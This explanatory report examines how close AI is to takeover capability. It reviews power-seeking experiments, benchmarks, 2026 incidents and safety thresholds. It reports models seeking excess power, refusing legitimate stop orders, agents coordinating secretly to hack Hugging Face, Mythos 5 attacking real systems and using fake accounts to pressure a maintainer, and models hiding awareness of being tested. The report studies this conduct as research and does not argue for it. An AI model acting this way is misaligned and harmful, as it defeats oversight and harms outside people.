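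The experiment had four versions. In one, the model faced termination if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests. In another, it learned that people would check its work for shortcuts. The third combined both conditions, and the fourth had neither. Each model ran each version ten times, for a total of 2,800 tasks. Another AI model read the logs and flagged 51 tasks in which a model had taken more power than it needed. Human reviewers agreed with 40 of these flags, or 1.4% of all tasks.

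The corrected rates ranged from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Gemini's rate is slightly too high and Grok's slightly too low. Gemini often started later tasks before they were assigned, which looks more like confusion than power-seeking. Grok gave up early on hard tasks, so it rarely reached situations where extra power would have helped. The threat of termination had no clear effect. The judge flagged seven tasks with the threat alone and 14 with neither the threat nor the warning, too few to compare.

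Two results are less comforting. Models that needed 16 to 20 turns for a task sought power in 8.7% of cases, compared with 1% when they needed five or fewer. Gemini's confusion may explain some of the increase, but a takeover would be a long and difficult task, so rates from easy tasks may not apply to it. Models also resisted orders to stop. During the runs, researchers sent a security alert with the correct code, telling the model to abandon its task. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60–70% of the alerts, reasoning that they came from a user and were probably a trick. That suspicion would be useful against a real impostor, but here it stopped a legitimate operator from interrupting the model.

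To check their method, Azarm and colleagues explicitly told one model to seek power, and the judge caught it in all 40 runs. The judge can therefore recognize blatant cases, but this test doesn't show whether it would spot subtle ones. The reviewers examined only a sample of the tasks that the judge had passed. Even a perfect record wouldn't rule out a low rate of power-seeking, because a model that seeks power in 0.75% of tasks has about a 5% chance of getting through 400 independent tasks without doing so.

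The study also provides little evidence about an AI that would seek power only when the gain was worth the risk, because full control of a disposable test machine is worth almost nothing to it.

### TakeOverBench

TakeOverBench is a website that collects scores like these to track progress towards a takeover. Its makers are Existential Risk Observatory and PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a temporary pause on training the most powerful models. They reviewed dozens of public benchmarks and matched the best ones to the capabilities in the 2023 paper. In spring 2026, the best scores were:

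| Ability | Benchmark | Best score | Months since last update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational awareness | Situational Awareness Dataset | 85% | 4 |
| Self-proliferation | RepliBench | 68% | 13 |
| Chemical weapons | ChemBench | 66% | 13 |
| AI development | MLE-bench | 61% | 4 |
| Persuasion | MakeMeSay | 60% | 13 |
| Hacking | CyBench | 55% | 6 |
| Biological weapons | Virology Capability Test | 48% | 4 |
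| Political strategy | ForecastBench | 23% | 7 |
| Long-horizon planning | METR's time horizon | 12% | 4 |

Some of the benchmarks only loosely match the abilities they are paired with. ForecastBench tests how well a model predicts events, but a good forecaster may be bad at politics. Deception is on all three lists of dangerous abilities, but no benchmark here tests it.

The planning score depends heavily on which time horizon counts as 100%. TakeOverBench originally used eight hours. In a comment on Otto's announcement, Thomas Kwa, who has co-written METR's research on time horizons, said that METR's initial guess at a warning level was 40 hours. He noted that people can't really start a viable company using plans that take only about a week of work. A week after its launch, TakeOverBench switched to 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.5's score of 12% corresponds to a horizon of just under five hours,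 which would have been 60% on the old scale. By November, the best models could finish tasks that take people about a work week, which would put them near 100% on the new scale.

TakeOverBench also links the abilities to four takeover scenarios, in which an AI uses weapons of mass destruction, manipulates people on a large scale, improves itself beyond human control, or colludes with other AIs in powerful positions. The self-improvement scenario requires only AI development, so a reader could misread the table as showing that this scenario is 61% complete. The collusion scenario requires planning, situational awareness and political strategy, but TakeOverBench doesn't measure how well AIs collude.

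When a reader asked whether a projected score of 100% meant a takeover, Otto answered "Not really", because nobody knows what level of capability a takeover would require. The makers hope to analyse takeover scenarios more carefully, work out what level of each ability would be dangerous in each scenario, and then find or build tests for those levels. This is the right order, but it means the existing percentages measure only progress on the benchmarks, not distance from takeover.

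### How good is the evidence?

The October 2026 review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence* examines how far such tests should be trusted. It covers 19 studies of its eight properties. Three authors independently rated each study on whether it measured what it was meant to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether the result would hold outside the experiment. They settled disagreements by majority vote. A study that was clearly inadequate in any of these ways counted as "speculative", even if its result was dramatic.

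The review rates loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence and is not an estimate of probability. Six of the eight properties got the same rating. Self-replication was "speculative" because one study supported it and another, RepliBench, gave evidence against it. Situational awareness was "weakly implausible". No study did well on whether its result would hold in the real world.

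The labels depend a lot on how strict the raters were. Only strategic deception would remain weakly plausible under stricter scoring, while all eight properties would be at least weakly plausible under more generous scoring. The rules for combining studies can also give a property with fewer studies a higher rating. One imperfect study was enough to make a property weakly plausible, but self-replication was rated lower because its two studies disagreed. The ratings of individual studies are therefore more useful than the overall labels.

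The review is also less current than its date suggests. Its search for studies ended in August 2025, and the newest models in those studies are from the middle of that year. Its conclusion about situational awareness already looks out of date, since later models routinely suspect they are being tested.

Better tests may not fully solve the problem because, according to the review, researchers can't responsibly make a test of the most dangerous abilities completely realistic. For example, nobody should release an AI onto the internet to find out whether it can survive there. In 2026, some agents reached real systems anyway.

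### When agents acted on real systems

The largest incident involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI's agents hacked the company over several days, coordinating on an unauthorized message board. About 700 agents were involved, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, but they worked together towards goals that none could have achieved alone.

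Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models got into other organizations' systems. All four happened during hacking tests built by the same outside partner, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Claude was told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 records of Claude's work. It didn't find the fourth, from January 2026, until August. It then searched 481 million records, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no other incidents as serious.

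In July, UK AISI discovered a different kind of incident in its own tests of Claude Mythos 5. The model was asked to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the test that affected real people or organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that this caused no real-world harm.

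These incidents are better evidence of hacking ability than any benchmark, because the systems were real. The Hugging Face incident is also the most direct evidence so far that large numbers of agents can coordinate without anyone arranging it, which Karnofsky assumes in his argument from numbers. It is weaker evidence about whether AIs with conflicting goals would cooperate, or whether cooperation would last if one of them could gain by informing on the others. The fake accounts show that Mythos 5 tried to manipulate someone, but not that it is good at manipulation.

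The incidents provide little or no evidence about political strategy, weapons, or an AI's ability to support itself for months. They also don't show that agents could keep what they had gained once people fought back, which is much harder than getting into a system whose owner isn't expecting an attack. OpenAI and Anthropic remained in control of their models, and investigators could study what the agents had done.

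The incidents provide different evidence about propensity. In Anthropic's four cases, Claude had good reason to believe that its targets were simulated, because its instructions said so. Mythos 5 had less reason to believe this. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated UK AISI's test as a simulation and found that the model frequently decided, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking weren't real. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. Mythos 5 was trying to finish a task, to the detriment of other people, and none of this suggests that it wanted power.

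### From test results to takeover

Testing abilities and agents separately can underestimate or overestimate how dangerous a system is. A test of any single agent in the Hugging Face incident would have missed what 700 of them could do together. But a system can also be less dangerous than its separate scores suggest if one step is weak, as in the toy model of a takeover plan. Without tests of whole plans, researchers can't tell which effect is larger.

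Tests also rarely include an active opponent. RepliBench has no security team that notices a theft and changes the passwords, and nobody in the SysAdmin study was competing with the models for control of the machine. In January 2026, Kwa described AI as bad at settings with opponents or with many agents. AI had clearly improved at settings with many agents by the time of the Hugging Face incident. There is much less evidence about how it performs against opponents, although that matters more for takeover.

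A third problem is that models can recognize tests. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend). If a model behaved well whenever it suspected a test, only the other 4% or so of results would show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one.

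But the 96% figure doesn't by itself show that the model can tell tests from real use. If the model were almost as suspicious during ordinary work, it couldn't use its suspicion to behave well only during tests. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports an earlier and more direct result. Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but mentioned this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Someone who relied on the model to mention its suspicions would therefore miss most of them.

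A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. Anthropic looked for this using tools that examine a model's internal activity, and found that awareness of being tested shaped a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit records, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little or no indication of how large the change was, or whether it made the model behave better or worse. A model might behave better because it thinks someone is watching, but Mythos 5 attacked real people partly because it had decided that they were part of a test. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model believes the situation isn't real.

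The experts who met in Singapore said that abilities and behaviours that undermine control are a major practical challenge for safety testing. Their priorities included tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested, secure access for independent testers, and clear red lines for abilities that could undermine human control. They also warned that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety tests, which makes it harder for people to check the oversight. For example, Anthropic used Claude to search 9.2 million of Claude's own records, which were too many for people to read by hand.

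Finally, evaluation results quickly go out of date. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, quoted by Axios, warned that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months." In February, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) cited an estimate that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling every seven months. By November the estimate was about 3.6 months. Over the 13 months since the RepliBench score in the table, the tasks AI can complete would become about 3.6 times longer at the slower rate and about 12 times longer at the faster rate. Bengio and colleagues judged, also in February, that AI agents could not yet work alone for long periods, and that judgement is out of date for the same reason.

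Despite these problems, evaluations are still most useful when a model clearly fails at something every plausible takeover plan needs, even though testers tried their best to elicit the ability. A pass is much harder to interpret. It removes one reason to be confident that the model can't take over, but it doesn't show that the model has the other abilities it would need.

As models pass more tests, arguments for their safety have to rely on something other than what they can't do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight main claims about the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Most of the others concern whether the models are misaligned and whether safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if they were. Anthropic lists several limitations, including that models may have stronger covert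 capabilities than it believes, that they may recognize tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities and propensities may change suddenly as models grow.

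## How far apart the thresholds are, and whether they are conflated

No test measures how close AI is to being able to take over, so people often rely on forecasts of other milestones. A forecast of human-level AI or superintelligence is a good substitute only if takeover capability arrives at about the same time, which depends on the order of the thresholds and the gaps between them.

### Three possible orders

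By definition, human-level AI can't come after superintelligence, but takeover capability could come before both, between them or after both.

An AI could become capable of takeover before it matches humans at every task only if it can do without the skills it is weak in, use other skills instead, or get others to supply them. An AI with a poor long-term memory might succeed if it could complete the takeover in days, and one that couldn't operate machinery might get people to do it. There must also be vulnerabilities that the AI's strengths allow it to exploit. An AI that excels at hacking, for example, gains little if the weapons it needs are offline. Takeover capability becomes more likely to come first as people connect AI to more systems.

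Takeover capability could instead arrive between human level and superintelligence. Matching people at everything would then not be enough, and the AI would need a further advantage, such as a huge number of cooperating copies, much greater speed or a modest lead over the best humans. Defenders would also have to lack comparable AI that they could trust. Karnofsky's population of remote workers and Yudkowsky and Soares's Sable both fall roughly in this range.

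Takeover capability would come after superintelligence only if defences improved about as fast as AI. People would need to keep control of weapons, factories and power stations, and to have loyal AI nearly as capable as the most capable system. A superintelligent AI then could not take over until it gained some physical means of acting, and if defenders always prevented that, it might never be able to.

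*AI 2027* is not a clear example of this last order, although its AI becomes superintelligent in 2027 and kills people only in 2030. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that 2030 is the earliest the AI could have automated enough of the economy to survive without people. Lifland told AXRP that the AIs in the story are "not in a rush" and want to be nearly certain of surviving on their own. An AI may be capable of a successful attack long before it attacks, so the date of the attack doesn't show when it became capable.

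A model can also lose the ability to take over. If a government replaced the vulnerable software in its power grid, a model that would probably have succeeded in January might no longer be likely to in March. A model can't lose human-level ability this way. So the order of the thresholds could differ between two countries, or reverse within one.

Today's systems are better at some skills than others, which makes the first order more plausible than it would be if all skills improved at the same pace. But a single weak skill would rule it out if every workable takeover plan needed that skill.

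### Forecasts of the gap

The AI Futures Project publishes the most detailed forecasts of how long it will take to get from an automated coder, which can replace a company's coding staff, to superintelligence. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 30% chance that this would take less than a year and a 60% chance of less than three years. The project's model gave 26% and 43% with Lifland's settings. Lifland raised both figures, mainly because the model leaves out how AI could speed up chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

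In the AXRP interview, recorded before the project's April update, Lifland estimated a median gap of two years and about a one in five chance of a gap of at least ten years.

Readers can't work out these gaps by subtracting one median date from another. In the same interview, Lifland's median dates were about 2032 for an automated coder and 2035 for AI that matches top experts at nearly everything (TED-AI), though the median gap was only about 1.25 years. To see how this can happen, suppose there are three equally likely futures:

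| Automated coder | TED-AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2038 | 10 years |
| 2030 | 2031 | 1 year |
| 2032 | 2033 | 1 year |

The median dates, 2030 and 2033, are three years apart, but the median gap is one year. A few very slow futures push the later date back without changing the typical gap.

In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both also moved their forecasts for TED-AI about a year and a half earlier.

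In a reply to a reader on the AI Futures Project's blog, Lifland said the biggest reason he and Kokotajlo expect an automated coder at different dates is that they disagree about how long a task it would have to complete 80% of the time. Kokotajlo's median is a task that takes a person one year, and Lifland's is 125 years. Kokotajlo thinks an automated coder could get by with a lower success rate, and he counts less time for work that many people do in parallel.

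The difference between one year and 125 years moves the date by only 14 months. It amounts to about seven doublings, which would take two and a half years at Lifland's current rate of one every 4.5 months, but later doublings come faster in the model.

Kokotajlo and Lifland expect different gaps between an automated coder and superintelligence mainly because they disagree about how quickly AI will improve at research taste. Kokotajlo's estimate is 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, and Lifland's was 2.1. Changing only this number from 3 to 2.1 in Kokotajlo's version of the model lengthens the gap from 1 year to 1.75 years. The effect compounds because slower improvement in taste also slows the research that would improve taste further.

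The August update changed both forecasters' estimates a little. The AI Futures Project had previously left out the time it takes to train a new model before a better algorithm is useful, and including it made very fast takeoffs less likely. In the other direction, Lifland raised his estimate of the taste rate from 2.1 to 2.3 after seeing unpublished results from P-Zero Research, which found that one model was about as good as human experts at choosing experiments when the answers could be checked. Kokotajlo kept his estimate of the taste rate at 3.

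A reader pointed out to Lifland that his and Kokotajlo's forecasts had not converged, even though Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI was less than two and a half years away. Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning. The two share a model and most of their data, so their forecasts should be converging by now if evidence were settling the question.

The April update moved automated coding earlier, but that doesn't necessarily shorten the gap between it and later thresholds. In the original model, early automation and fast takeoff tend to go together because the same settings produce both. Kokotajlo wasn't sure this was right, because companies would have far more chips if automation came later, and AI could then improve extremely quickly once it began doing the research.

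Davidson's older model, from a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated a different gap, between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. Davidson's best guess was that crossing this gap would require 10,000 times as much effective compute, and the model's median estimate of the time it would take was three years. The gap begins well before human-level AI and ends around it, so the three years can't be compared directly with Lifland's two.

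None of these forecasts ends at takeover capability, because their models simulate chips, code and research but not the defences an AI would face.

### The case for a narrow gap

MIRI's *The Problem*, an introduction to AI as an extinction threat, argues that AI with human-level generality will probably lead to superintelligence quickly. Its first reason is that nothing special happens at human level. Go programs went from never beating even the weakest professionals to never losing to the best within about a year, and AlphaGo Zero passed every human player after three days of training without human games. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky used the closely related AlphaZero to make the same point against people who expected AI to slow down once it had nothing left to learn from humans.

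MIRI's other reasons concern hardware and design. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Developers can often make an AI bigger by connecting more chips, while the width of the birth canal limited how large human brains could grow. An AI can also help redesign itself. MIRI therefore expects weak AIs to have a strange mix of abilities and strong AIs to be well outside the human range, with little time between the two stages.

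These are good reasons to think that AI won't stop at human level, but they are much weaker evidence about how long AI will take to pass it. A single useful thought may need an enormous number of transistor operations, so we can't work out how fast an AI thinks from switching speed alone. Go is also unusually easy for a program to practise.

In an earlier version of the essay, MIRI went further and claimed that AI vastly outstrips people almost as soon as it can do a task at all. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objected in the comments that this was false of chess, mathematics, essay writing and coding, among other things. One of the essay's defenders agreed that the claim was exaggerated. Chess programs took about 40 years to go from playing about as well as people to playing far better, and Go programs took about eight years to go from playing at all to beating everyone. The defender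 suggested a weaker claim, that within "a handful of years" of AI catching up with professionals, people usually can no longer compete.

That is a much weaker claim, and it fits Lifland's median gap of two years quite well. The version of *The Problem* (2024) now on MIRI's website also describes AI as "surpassing" human abilities in games, while the version with the comments has "vastly surpassing".

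Yudkowsky and Soares also argue, in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* on their book's website, that smooth progress in a system can produce a sudden change in what it does, which they call a threshold effect. In a nuclear chain reaction, for example, a little extra uranium can raise the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces from 0.99 to 1.01. If the reaction starts with 1,000 neutrons, fewer than one will be left after 1,000 generations at the lower rate, but there will be about 21 million at the higher rate.

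Yudkowsky and Soares think something similar happened with intelligence. Human brains have the same main parts as chimpanzee brains and are three or four times larger. They grew gradually, but only humans have been to the moon. AI models grew about a thousandfold in the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4, if an unofficial estimate of GPT-4's size is right. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know where AI's thresholds are. What AI still lacks could be long-term memory, the ability to build smarter AI, or something nobody is looking for.

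The comparison with chimpanzees shows that a jump is possible, but it is poor evidence for a short gap. People with brains much like ours lived for hundreds of thousands of years before anyone built a rocket. Much of our power came from knowledge that built up later, as Grace's comparison of a Stone Age genius with a modern American suggests. AI starts with that knowledge, which could make its rise faster than ours. As Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say, it could also mean that language and science can't produce another sudden jump, because AI has already had the benefit of them.

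They also think the speed doesn't affect the outcome, because AI that keeps improving will surpass people eventually. They see a possible jump mainly as a reason to act early, because anyone who waits until AI is slightly better than every human at every mental task may have very little time left.

### What a few years of human-level AI would change

Shlegeris disagreed with MIRI about whether the gap matters. In the comments under *The Problem*, he argued that superintelligence will arrive in a very different world if AIs about as good as people at software, AI research, computer security and remote work have already existed for several years. Everyone will have seen that AI is a huge deal, and researchers could study how human-level AIs go wrong and use them for safety research or to guard against more capable systems. He thought those AIs might be dangerous too, but that people could probably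 control them.

Shlegeris thought a three-year window would make takeover about a third as likely, and put the overall chance of takeover at around 35%, which is still very high. Shlegeris's complaint was mostly that MIRI's argument was missing a step. Shlegeris compared it to warning that America will be invaded from the east when the invasion could just as easily come from the west. The advice might be the same, but readers can't judge the warning properly if it describes only one possibility.

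One of the essay's defenders replied that nobody can predict the shape of such a window well enough to rely on it. The defender also thought the ways it might save people, such as AI solving the alignment problem or researchers learning to read AI's thoughts, were likely to fail together. But another commenter gave a 60% chance that AIs would not scheme (secretly work against their developers) until somewhat after they had surpassed top experts at nearly everything. If that is right, people could hand much of the safety work to AI while it was still trustworthy.

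Yudkowsky denied that slow progress would solve the central problem. He compared developing AI gradually to raising a dragon in a city. Experience with the baby dragon helps, but it eventually grows strong enough to burn the city down, and whatever people learned from the baby has to work on the adult the first time. He imagined two dozen things changing between the safe stage and the dangerous one. Even if people saw signs of 12 of them in weaker systems and predicted another six, the remaining six would still surprise them.

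Shlegeris replied that a change of circumstances doesn't by itself make failure likely, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. He argued that someone has to show which change would break the safety methods. He accepted that AI acting against its developers would be a special case, because it could behave well until it was able to defeat them.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who has argued for a gradual takeoff, made a similar objection to Yudkowsky. Christiano agrees that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, when failure would be fatal, but disagrees that they can learn nothing useful from earlier experiments and failures. He thinks Yudkowsky often treats the first claim as if it implied the second.

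The critical try in this debate is the point where AI becomes capable of takeover. When Shlegeris suggested this, Yudkowsky replied that other changes mattered too, including AI becoming smarter than any individual, AI becoming smarter than humanity and AI models writing their successors. These changes are similar to the other thresholds, and they don't have to arrive together. If they came a year apart, developers would have a year to study each one before the next. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore strongest if the gaps are short, although even with long gaps, nobody could safely rehearse the last step.

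The gap might also matter because, according to Bayesian Investor's *Comments on MIRI's The Problem* (2025), an AI about as capable as Elon Musk might not want to build a smarter one, which could have different goals. It might therefore warn its developers or sabotage the project. Bayesian Investor is about 85% confident that AI will be able to convince most voters that AI is a bigger concern than nuclear weapons before it is capable of world conquest.

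But an AI that could convince voters might not do so, and one that wanted power would have good reason not to. The public has also been slow to react so far. In August 2026, AI Futures Project said the biggest error in *AI 2027*'s predictions was about public attention to AI, because the survey it used showed no increase. Its members suspected the survey was a poor measure, since AI seemed much more prominent to them than a year earlier. Either way, a few years of human-level AI would help only if people noticed it and used the time.

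### Evidence about one threshold used for another

Examples of people mixing up the thresholds are easy to find. Around the start of 2026, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had changed his forecast. He had changed when he expected AI to be able to code on its own and speed up its own development, but the Irish Examiner's headline was *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. A later date for automated coding makes a later takeover more likely, but it doesn't give a date for takeover, which also depends on what happens after coding is automated.

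AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) corrects other mistakes in this coverage. Some articles compared the project's old most likely year with its new median. When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AGI was 2027 and his median was 2028, so this comparison would have shown a one-year delay even if he hadn't changed his mind. His median had moved about two years later.

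The same post contains a milder version of the problem. It charts Kokotajlo's median date for AGI since 2018, but the figure for November 2020 is for the point of no return, the one for November 2023 is for automating 99% of remote jobs, and one from April 2025 is for the intelligence explosion. The project gives the source of each figure. But the point of no return could come years before AGI, so part of any shift in the charted dates may be due to a change of milestone.

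MIRI makes a similar substitution in *The Problem*. As evidence that many scientists are raising the alarm about superintelligence, it quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicting that AI could reach a level called ASL-4 between 2025 and 2028. MIRI explains that Anthropic linked this level to AI that can copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown indefinitely, or that becomes a leading national security risk. An AI could meet either description without outperforming the best humans at virtually everything, so the quotation is better evidence about dangerous capabilities than about superintelligence.

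People also conflate capabilities with propensities. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) asks whether doomsday is possible yet, and first answers that experts generally agree today's chatbots aren't plotting to end the world. That answer addresses the chatbots' propensities, although the question was about capabilities. The article then gives a more relevant answer from the *International AI Safety Report*, that current systems aren't capable of causing a loss of control.

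Vague milestones make these mistakes harder to spot. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to define the term more precisely before estimating the probability at about 6%. Without a definition, supporters could say an impressive coding system fulfilled the prediction, and critics could say it didn't by pointing to anything the system still did badly.

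These cases show that even people who know the subject well sometimes conflate the thresholds, but a handful of examples can't show how common this is.

### Two opposite errors

Treating the thresholds as one can make people too relaxed or too alarmed. They are too relaxed if they take a missing human skill as proof of safety. No model in Epoch's tests met Epoch's standard for its own employees, yet OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face that same year. Anyone who waited for AI to do office work reliably before worrying that it could break into companies would have started worrying too late.

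The second error is to take human-level scores as proof that takeover is close. An AI could get full marks on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues while having few copies of itself, no access to anything important, and alert people watching it, none of which the test measures.

The first error is more dangerous if takeover capability comes early, because people would see no reason to prepare. The second wastes effort and makes later warnings less believable. One person can make both errors, for example by dismissing AI because it has a poor memory and then panicking when a new model passes an exam.

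### Does it matter if the gaps are only months?

There is a reasonable case for treating the thresholds as one event. *AI 2027* put a superhuman coder, a superhuman AI researcher and superintelligence within months of each other. If that is roughly right, anyone who needs more than a few months to respond can treat them as simultaneous. For example, if a government takes two years to pass and enforce a law, and starts when AI automates coding, then with Kokotajlo's one-year gap the law would take effect a year after superintelligence arrived.

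The defence doesn't require certainty that the gap is short, because it makes sense to prepare first for the case that leaves the least time. Lifland told AXRP that slower takeoffs are plausible but feel less pressing, because people could do something about them later.

This is a good argument about deadlines, but it doesn't justify using the same evidence for every threshold. In December 2025, Lifland still gave a 40% chance that the gap between an automated coder and superintelligence would be longer than three years. If it were, a plan that assumed a few months would waste most of that time. Even a short gap could be useful. If AI made research ten times faster, six months would produce five years' worth of work, and companies could devote some of it to defences if they had decided to beforehand.

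The defence also assumes that takeover capability arrives with or after the other thresholds. If an uneven system could take over while still worse than people at some tasks, people watching for human-level AI or superintelligence would be watching for the wrong thing, however long or short the gap between the two.

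## Which thresholds rules use, and which they should use

Most rules for AI developers can apply before AI reaches human level or superintelligence. Companies usually promise to act when a model gains a particular dangerous ability, while lawmakers rely on how much computing went into training it. Either threshold might catch takeover-capable AI in time, but neither directly measures whether a model could take over.

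### What triggers duties today

The three leading American developers each publish a framework that links capability thresholds to safeguards. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, and the other two cover automated research and misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. That version took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current in December. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself, each with a "High" and a "Critical" level. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development too. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework has levels for weapons, hacking, manipulation, AI research and misalignment.

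The two most important laws use training compute as their first threshold. As passed in 2024, the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce that risk, and a voluntary code of practice explains how. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, covers models above 10^26 FLOP. It places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must report serious incidents and publish a safety framework with their own thresholds.

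| Rules | AI research | Hacking | Loss of control | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | AI could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles | No threshold | AI has enough access and stealth to make irreversible sabotage plausible | Not used |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High: AI helps each researcher as much as a mid-career engineer would. Critical: AI research is fully automated | Critical: AI alone can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems | No threshold, but OpenAI studies related abilities | Not used |
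| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI greatly speeds up AI progress, or could automate any Google team that works on AI | AI gives substantial help with very damaging attacks | AI is stealthy enough that Google can't rule out its undermining human control | Not used |
| EU AI Act and code | Developers set their own levels | Developers must assess it and set their own levels | Developers must assess it and set their own levels | 10^25 FLOP |
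| California's SB 53 | Developers set their own levels | A deadly or very costly cyberattack without human oversight counts as catastrophic | Evading a developer's control counts if it causes similar harm | 10^26 FLOP |

Human-level AI and superintelligence don't appear in the table. OpenAI's 2018 charter contains a rare rule that does use AGI. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with another safety-conscious project, and start helping it, if that project comes close to building AGI first. The charter suggests this might apply when the project has a better-than-even chance of success within two years, but OpenAI would decide whether that condition was met, using its own definition of AGI.

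Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI comes closest to takeover capability. It depends on what the AI can do, what it has access to, and how much people rely on it. The AI needs only a "moderate capacity" for working alone and deceiving people. The threshold covers sabotage that makes a later catastrophe permanently and substantially more likely, for example by corrupting the training of the next model, even if the sabotage isn't itself a takeover. An AI could therefore cross this threshold well before it could take over.

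Compute is a much cruder measure, but a regulator can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. However, the same amount of compute produces a more capable model every year. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a developer could match a model trained with 10^25 FLOP using 10^24 FLOP about two years later. If AI research doubled that pace, to ninefold a year, it would take just over one year. Compute also doesn't measure how many copies of a model are running or what they have access to. These weaknesses matter less in the two laws than they would in a ban, because the laws mainly use compute to decide which developers have to assess their models. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it complies with both laws, OpenAI uses the legal definitions to determine which models are covered and then applies its own risk assessment.

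Crossing a threshold doesn't necessarily stop development either. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The February 2026 version dropped that approach. Anthropic reasons that if only careful companies pause, the least careful ones set the pace of development.

Anthropic still promises to delay a model that crosses its research threshold until there is a strong case that the risk is contained, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so it offers the least protection in a close race. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would likewise consider releasing even a model with Critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one.

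### OpenAI's "critical" finding

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, said the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model still in development. Critical is the top level of OpenAI's framework. A model reaches it if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and turn them into working attacks. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

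OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. It had already been tightening security on its research systems after its agents, not including Astra, hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models and a longer pause for its largest planned run. OpenAI also began monitoring all of Astra's tool use. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity that triggered it. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the computing it covers.

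On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra met the Critical definition. Astra scored perfectly on a test of turning known flaws into attacks. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 newer flaws, and during that test Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In assessments led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system.

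In the same announcement, OpenAI said Astra's safeguards were good enough for release, with its most advanced hacking abilities limited at first to a small group of testers. OpenAI had restarted the large training run on August 28, three weeks after the first warning. In a trap modelled on the Hugging Face incident, the previous model, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack surrounding systems in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with hacking, up from 59%. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the model, someone who made ten would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Refusals alone would therefore not be enough, though other safeguards, such as automatic filters and account bans, would lower that chance.

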